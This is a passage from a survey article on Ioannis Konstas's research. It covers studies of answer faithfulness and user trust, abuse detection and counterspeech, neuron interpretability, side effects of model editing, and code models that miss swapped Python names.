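| GPT-3 alone | 38.0% | 22.0% | 45% (43%) | 66% |
| People | 10.8% | 93.0% | 74% (46%) | 6% |

GPT-3 with passages was less faithful than the baseline, but the crowdworkers chose it about twice as often, and nearly half of the answers they chose were unfaithful. They could see the correct passage but apparently didn't always check the answers against it.

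The paper attributes much of this to GPT-3's habit of repeating the question, but the preference test can't isolate that cause. GPT-3's answers with passages averaged 24 words and the baseline's averaged nine, so people may have preferred the fuller answers. The human answers repeated few of the question's words, yet people chose them most often. An "unfaithful" answer was also not necessarily false, since it could count as unfaithful for adding a true fact missing from the passage. The researchers did not check such additions.

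A third experiment isolated the effect of wording. The researchers edited pairs of answers so that they differed in only one respect, and asked people which they trusted more. They used 15 pairs for each feature and collected 20 judgements for each pair. People chose the answer that repeated more of the question 58% of the time and the other answer 32%. They also trusted full sentences more than fragments, by 66% to 26%, and answers without pronouns more than answers with them, by 49% to 31%.

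But every answer in this experiment was faithful, and the participants knew it. The study therefore found that echoing increases trust in good answers, and that people often prefer unfaithful answers from a system that echoes a lot. It did not directly test whether echoing makes people trust a bad answer, though the two results make that plausible. GPT-3 is several generations old, so its scores don't show how faithful current models are.

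### Online abuse and how to answer it

Cercas Curry and colleagues estimated that about 5% of users' interactions with Alana in 2017 contained profanity or abuse. For 2018 they trained a detector and tuned it to avoid false alarms, since a wrongly accused user might leave. In tests it caught only 18% of offensive remarks and 5% of sexual or hateful ones. When it caught one, Alana might scold the user with "Do you talk to your mother like that?" or change the subject.

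Konstas's later work is about abuse aimed at people, particularly online gender-based violence. In 2023 he and four colleagues reviewed 63 datasets and other resources for detecting it, and criticised them for lacking input from experts and from people who had experienced such abuse. In 2024 he and others found that crowdworkers with more authoritarian attitudes were more likely to label a text sexist, while those who scored higher on measures of sexist attitudes or support for social hierarchy were less likely to. A classifier trained on such labels learns these differences.

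Another option is counterspeech, which means replying to hateful posts instead of deleting them. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, with Konstas as last author, reviewed 74 computer-science publications on the subject in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (2025). Early projects had worked closely with campaigners. For example, staff of non-governmental organisations wrote the replies for CONAN, a 2019 dataset. Later researchers often reused existing data instead. Nearly half of the publications took their hate speech or counterspeech from existing datasets, and two-thirds of those used CONAN or one of its successors. In 26 publications, the researchers themselves or other academics, sometimes described as "experts", labelled or judged the replies. In 2024, Konstas and two colleagues had also taken 1,000 pairs of hate speech and counterspeech from an existing dataset and labelled the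 strategy behind each reply themselves.

The researchers also held focus groups with five British organisations that work on gender-based violence, from a national campaigning coalition to a small rural charity. They showed participants real abusive posts, mostly from X, and asked how best to respond. Participants wanted to know when a post had appeared, because replying to an old post can draw new attention to it. They also asked how many people had seen it, how many followers the perpetrator had, and whether the perpetrator knew the target. Two of the groups would use sarcasm or shaming against someone with a large following, but would reply more gently to a young person at risk of radicalisation, for example by asking how he would feel if the target were his sister. The datasets contain almost none of this context about the posts, and about 43% of the publications don't mention which group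 the hate speech was aimed at.

Participants also disagreed with some of the assumptions behind automated replies. Some charities have strict policies against engaging with perpetrators, so for them a useful reply would support the target or inform bystanders. A group of young survivors agreed that any machine-written reply should be labelled. They also agreed that the bot should not have a female persona, because people would dismiss it, but were split over whether it should be male or have no gender.

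All five organisations work on gender-based violence, so groups that deal with racist or religious hatred might give different advice. The researchers also did not test whether replies that follow this advice work better. They mainly recommend what information to collect before building a tool. Developers can gather follower counts, views and the surrounding conversation automatically. Trained annotators can record the type of abuse and who is involved, since a pile-on by many accounts may call for many quick replies rather than one careful one. Dinkar and colleagues advise developers to work with the organisations on questions such as whether a post contains illegal language or which local services could help the target.

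## Collaborations on interpretability and on testing model edits

The Story Cloze study found that a program can score well on a task without learning what the task's designers intended. In several later papers, Konstas and his co-authors tested more directly what models had learned.

The earliest of these, *CompGuessWhat?!* (2020), uses a guessing game in which one player asks questions to find out which object in a picture the other has in mind. Programs are usually scored on how often they pick the right object, but this can hide how little they know about it. In *Imagining Grounded Conceptual Representations from Perceptual Information in Situated Guessing Games* (2020), for example, one program picked the right object 63.0% of the time when it also received the objects' categories, while a version without the categories did so 46.0% of the time.

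*CompGuessWhat?!* adds two tests to the game. One uses objects from categories the program never saw in training. In the other, a small diagnostic classifier tries to recover the object's attributes from the program's internal representation of the dialogue. Success shows that the representation contains this information, though the program may not be using it to play. If the classifier fails, the representation probably holds little usable information about those attributes.

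### The link with Fazl Barez and Apart Research

In spring 2023 Konstas co-wrote three papers with Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher, on single neurons, model editing and computer code. Barez took his doctorate at the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, according to *Fazl Barez*, a profile from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The Edinburgh centre is run jointly by Heriot-Watt and the University of Edinburgh, and its *Annual Review 2021/2022* lists Barez among the students who started in 2019 and Konstas among the academic supervisors. The review does not match students with supervisors, and it is unclear whether Konstas supervised Barez or how they came to work together.

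On his website, Barez describes himself as co-director and head of research at Apart Research, an organisation that works on AI safety. Esben Kran, also of Apart, co-wrote the papers on neurons and editing. The editing experiments began at an Apart hackathon, and Apart helped fund the work on code. The papers list Konstas under Heriot-Watt or the robotics centre. All three single out Barez and the first author for their contributions, but not Konstas, so the conclusions should be credited to each team as a whole.

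### Neuron to Graph

A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for each token of a text. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often read the passages that activate it most and look for a pattern. This is slow, and it is hard to tell whether the pattern is right. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automated the process with a program that turns the passages into a graph. The graph predicts when the neuron will activate on new text, so researchers can compare its predictions with the neuron's actual activations.

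They studied a six-layer transformer with 3,072 neurons in each layer. Its design discourages many neurons from firing at once, which makes each neuron more likely to respond to one thing. For each neuron, they took the 20 passages from the model's training data that activated it most. They built the graph from ten and kept the other ten for testing.

Suppose a neuron fires most strongly on "except" in a long passage that contains "everyone except". The program first cuts the passage down to "except" alone. It then adds the preceding tokens back, one at a time, until the activation is at least half its value in the full passage. The shortened passage might be only "everyone except".

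The program then masks each remaining token in turn to see how far the activation falls. An earlier version of the paper, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), defines a token's importance as

importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked / original activation).

A token scores 1 if the neuron goes silent without it and 0 if masking it makes no difference.

Ten passages contain only some of the wordings that activate a neuron. To find more, the program uses a second language model, DistilBERT, to suggest replacements for the important tokens, such as "anyone" for "everyone". It then runs each new version through the original model and keeps those that produce at least half the previous activation.

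Finally, the program combines these examples into a graph. Each path starts at a token on which the neuron fires and runs backwards through the context required for the neuron to fire. Unimportant tokens become blanks that any token can fill. To predict the neuron's activation on a token in a new text, the program looks for a path that starts with that token and matches the tokens before it. If it finds one, it predicts the activation stored at the end of the path. Otherwise it predicts zero.

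The researchers counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum. They calculated precision, recall and F1 as in SMATCH, but counted firings instead of triples. For comparison, they built two lookup tables from the same ten passages. One records which tokens activated the neuron, whatever came before them, and the other also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Graph: F1 | Single-token table: F1 | Five-token context table: F1 |
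|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 (last) | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both tables in every layer. The single-token table caught most firings but also predicted many that didn't happen, while the table with context was usually right when it predicted a firing but missed most of them. But the graphs did much worse in later layers, and in the last one about six in ten of the firings they predicted were wrong.

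Foote and colleagues attribute this to more complex behaviour in the later layers, where neurons often respond to abstract concepts that many different words can express. A graph of exact tokens can't match a new word for the same concept. The test was easier than one on ordinary text, because every test passage was among the 20 that activated the neuron most. The results therefore show only how well the graphs describe a neuron's strongest responses.

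Building graphs for the whole model took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor. The researchers could then search all the neurons at once. In one search, they found a neuron that fires on many unrelated tokens when those tokens are part of a repeated sequence. In another, they found 60 pairs of neurons whose graphs overlapped by more than 90%, including an identical pair in layers 1 and 4. They suggested that the model might spread one concept over several neurons, or contain spare copies because its training sometimes switches neurons off at random, but they did not test either explanation.

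Some neurons responded to several unrelated patterns. One neuron's graph had separate parts for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English "a fun, over the top". Because of neurons like this, many researchers stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit of analysis. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), for example, Anthropic researchers trained a second network to break down the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 learned "features", which were easier to interpret than the neurons.

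### Changing one fact without disturbing others

Model editing changes a trained model's answer about one fact, for example to correct an outdated answer, without retraining the model on a full dataset. A good edit is specific, meaning it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) found that the standard test of specificity missed large side effects.

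They tested three methods:

- ROME makes a small, targeted change to the weights of one layer.
- MEMIT spreads a similar change over several layers.
- FT-L, a simple baseline, fine-tunes one layer with a limit on how far any weight can move.

The standard test came from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Researchers edit a model to accept one of the statements and then check its answers about other facts. They use false statements because the model is unlikely to have learned them in training, so a new answer must come from the edit.

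In one CounterFact example, the edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The test then uses prompts about other native French speakers, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The edited model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English". The specificity score is the share of these prompts that it passes.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspected that side effects would appear mainly when the text mentions the edited fact, so their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edit in front of every prompt. In the example, the text first states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and the model then has to complete the sentence about Montesquieu, where the right answer is still French.

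They illustrate the problem with a ROME edit that makes a model place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt first mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Related words such as "Vatican" became more likely too, which the original score can't detect because it compares only two words.

To capture such changes, the researchers added a measure based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. With P(*w*) for the probability that the original model gives to *w* as the next token, and P\*(*w*) for the probability after the edit, the measure is

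NKL = Σ P(*w*) log( P(*w*) / P\*(*w*) ),

where the sum covers every token *w* in the vocabulary. It is zero if the edit changes nothing and grows as the edited model gives less probability to tokens that the original favoured.

The next table gives the percentage of prompts that each model passed, first on CounterFact and then on CounterFact+.

| Method | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
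| No edit | 75 → 46 | 78 → 52 | 83 → 63 |
| FT-L | 52 → 21 | 71 → 38 | 79 → 54 |
| ROME | 72 → 11 | 76 → 14 | 79 → 33 |
| MEMIT | – | 77 → 32 | 82 → 40 |

Even the unedited models did worse on CounterFact+, probably because a model is more likely to output "English" when the word is already in the prompt. The effect of an edit is therefore the gap between the edited and unedited models on the same prompts. For GPT-J on CounterFact, no method scored more than four points below the unedited model. On CounterFact+, FT-L scored nine points below it, MEMIT 23 and ROME 30.

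KL divergence also rose much more for ROME and MEMIT than for FT-L. On GPT-J, the added sentence multiplied it by about five for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for FT-L. On GPT-2 XL, however, MEMIT had a slightly lower divergence than FT-L. The published values are useful only for comparison, because they are too small to match the formula. ROME's figure for GPT-J is 0.000018, which would mean the edits hardly changed the model's predictions. Yet the same edits moved the average gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers from 0.11 to −0.12. The researchers may have averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing, which would not change the ranking of the methods.

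FT-L has better specificity but is worse at carrying a new fact over to differently worded questions, so its specificity does not make it the better editor. The study tested only one edit at a time, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Specificity seemed to improve with model size, but the unedited models improved too, so the researchers could not tell whether the problem would disappear in much larger models.

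Later work found other side effects. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reported that a model edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT gradually loses earlier edits and general abilities, then abruptly breaks down. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single ROME edit can sometimes cause a collapse. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced such collapses to irregularities in ROME's code and offered a more stable version, so some of the damage came from the implementation rather than from editing itself.

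### Python with two names swapped

The third paper with Barez tested whether models that write code follow the code's meaning or its usual wording. In Python, `len` measures the length of something and `print` displays it, but a programmer can swap the two names with the line `len, print = print, len`. After the swap, `len(print(x))` correctly prints the length of `x`, and the usual `print(len(x))` is wrong.

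In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues took 1,000 Python functions from GitHub and added a line to each that swapped two of the built-in functions it used. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, and to a corrected version. Every model in this test gave the wrong version the higher probability every time.

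In two families of text models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, the larger models favoured the wrong version more strongly. Results for CodeGen, a family trained on code, barely changed with size. OpenAI's Codex improved with size, but the researchers had only two sizes to compare. They also gave chat models both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly 10–18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

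Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that language models lacked a deep, abstract understanding of what they process, and that scale alone would not provide it. The experiment is good evidence that these models relied on familiar wording. But the swaps are very unusual, and the researchers did not measure how often human programmers would miss them.

The first conclusion does not fit current models. They have written mathematical proofs that passed computer proof checkers, which accept a proof only if it uses every term according to its formal definition. A model that only imitated familiar wording would be unlikely to write such proofs.

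The claim about scale is harder to judge. Newer models differ from those of 2023 in training methods as well as size, so their progress doesn't show what scale alone could have done.

### Reasoning, retrieval and current interests

Konstas returned to the question of shortcuts in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas, 2024), a study of transitive reasoning, which combines two linked facts to reach a third. The researchers altered the facts in two sets of questions to remove cues that might give away the answer. Both models they tested, LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5, drew on words that the facts and questions shared. Flan-T5 was less affected when the researchers changed names or controlled for what the models already knew. They suggested that fine-tuning on relevant data might have taught Flan-T5 something about transitivity, but left that question for later work.

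In March 2026 Konstas was third of four authors on *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about how models find information in their input. *Retrievit* compares transformers, which can access every earlier token, with state space models, which compress earlier input into a fixed-size memory, and with hybrids of the two.

Konstas says in his Heriot-Watt University profile that his main goal is to build "Responsible, Safe, and Explainable AI Applications" that use language processing. His recent work uses a mechanistic approach, studying the internal workings of language models to understand how they reason and hold knowledge. He is also exploring the role of instructions in models that combine vision and language to control a robot's movements.
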